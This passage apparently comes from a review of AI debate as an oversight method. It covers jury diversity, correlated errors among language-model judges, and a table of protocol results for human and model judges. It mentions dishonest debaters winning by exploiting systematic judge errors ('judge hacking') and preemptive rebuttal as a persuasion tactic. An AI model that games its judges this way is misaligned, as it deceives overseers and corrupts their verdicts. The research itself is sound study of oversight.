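The evidence from people is more encouraging but less direct. Mock jurors stopped rewarding a driver for volunteering damaging information once the prosecutor pointed out the tactic, and a general warning gave people some protection against political persuasion by AI. Neither experiment required people to find a missing fact. A warning that names the missing objection would be more useful, but a critic would have to write it.

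### Using several judges

A group may know about an objection that one person would miss. Suppose one person in five knows why Venus is so hot. A jury of three then has a 49% chance of including at least one such person, and a jury of seven has a 79% chance. But if the jury only votes, the others can outvote the person who knows, so the jury needs some way to spread that knowledge.

Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises their work as showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. Diversity should help because a trick that works on one kind of judge may fail on another.

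Carro's team got their best human result from confidence-weighted votes by three people. They also tried panels of three to seven language models, both similar and diverse, with voting and with discussion, but none of these panels significantly improved accuracy.

When models discussed their verdicts in panels of similar judges, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, even though the minority judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. This fits the case for diverse juries, but any gain in the accuracy of the models' verdicts was too small to rule out chance.

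Models also tend to make the same mistakes. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) sums up how much correlated errors can shrink a panel of language models. In a simple model where every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ between their errors, n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two if ρ is about 0.44, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above about 2.3. If preemptive rebuttal sways most people in the same direction, a human jury would face the same limit.

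AISI's open research problems include weighting people's ratings by confidence, pooling the ratings, allowing discussion, and giving people more time to reflect. Carro's human experiment provides early evidence on all of these except extra time.

### Results from human and model judges

The table separates measured results from informal trials and proposals. None of the experiments varied preemptive rebuttal itself.

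| Change to the protocol | Source | Result | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer defends its own answer | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | More wrong puzzle solutions accepted, with little change on programs | Models |
| Critic added | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Macro-F1 7 to 16 points above self-defence on three of five pairs | Models |
| Rebuttal rounds removed | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | No measurable change in overall score | Models |
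| Opponent added to consultancy | *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Accuracy rose after debate but not after consultancy | People |
| Sequential turns | Carro and colleagues | Second speaker favoured in five of six match-ups | Models |
| Fixed speaking order | Liu and colleagues | First speaker apparently favoured | People |
| Cross-examination | Barnes and Christiano | Seemed to help in informal trials | People |
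| Checklist written by the system under review | Recchia and colleagues | 73% correct with it, 74% without | People |
| Sceptical instructions | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Lowered one judge's scores and raised another's | Models |
| Considering the opposite | Lord, Lepper and Preston | Less biased reading of evidence, with no AI arguments involved | People |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after debate | People |
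| Panels of three to seven | *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | No significant gain | Models |
| Listing objections before reading | Proposal | Apparently untested on AI arguments | None yet |
| Checklist from an independent expert | Proposal | Apparently untested on AI arguments | None yet |
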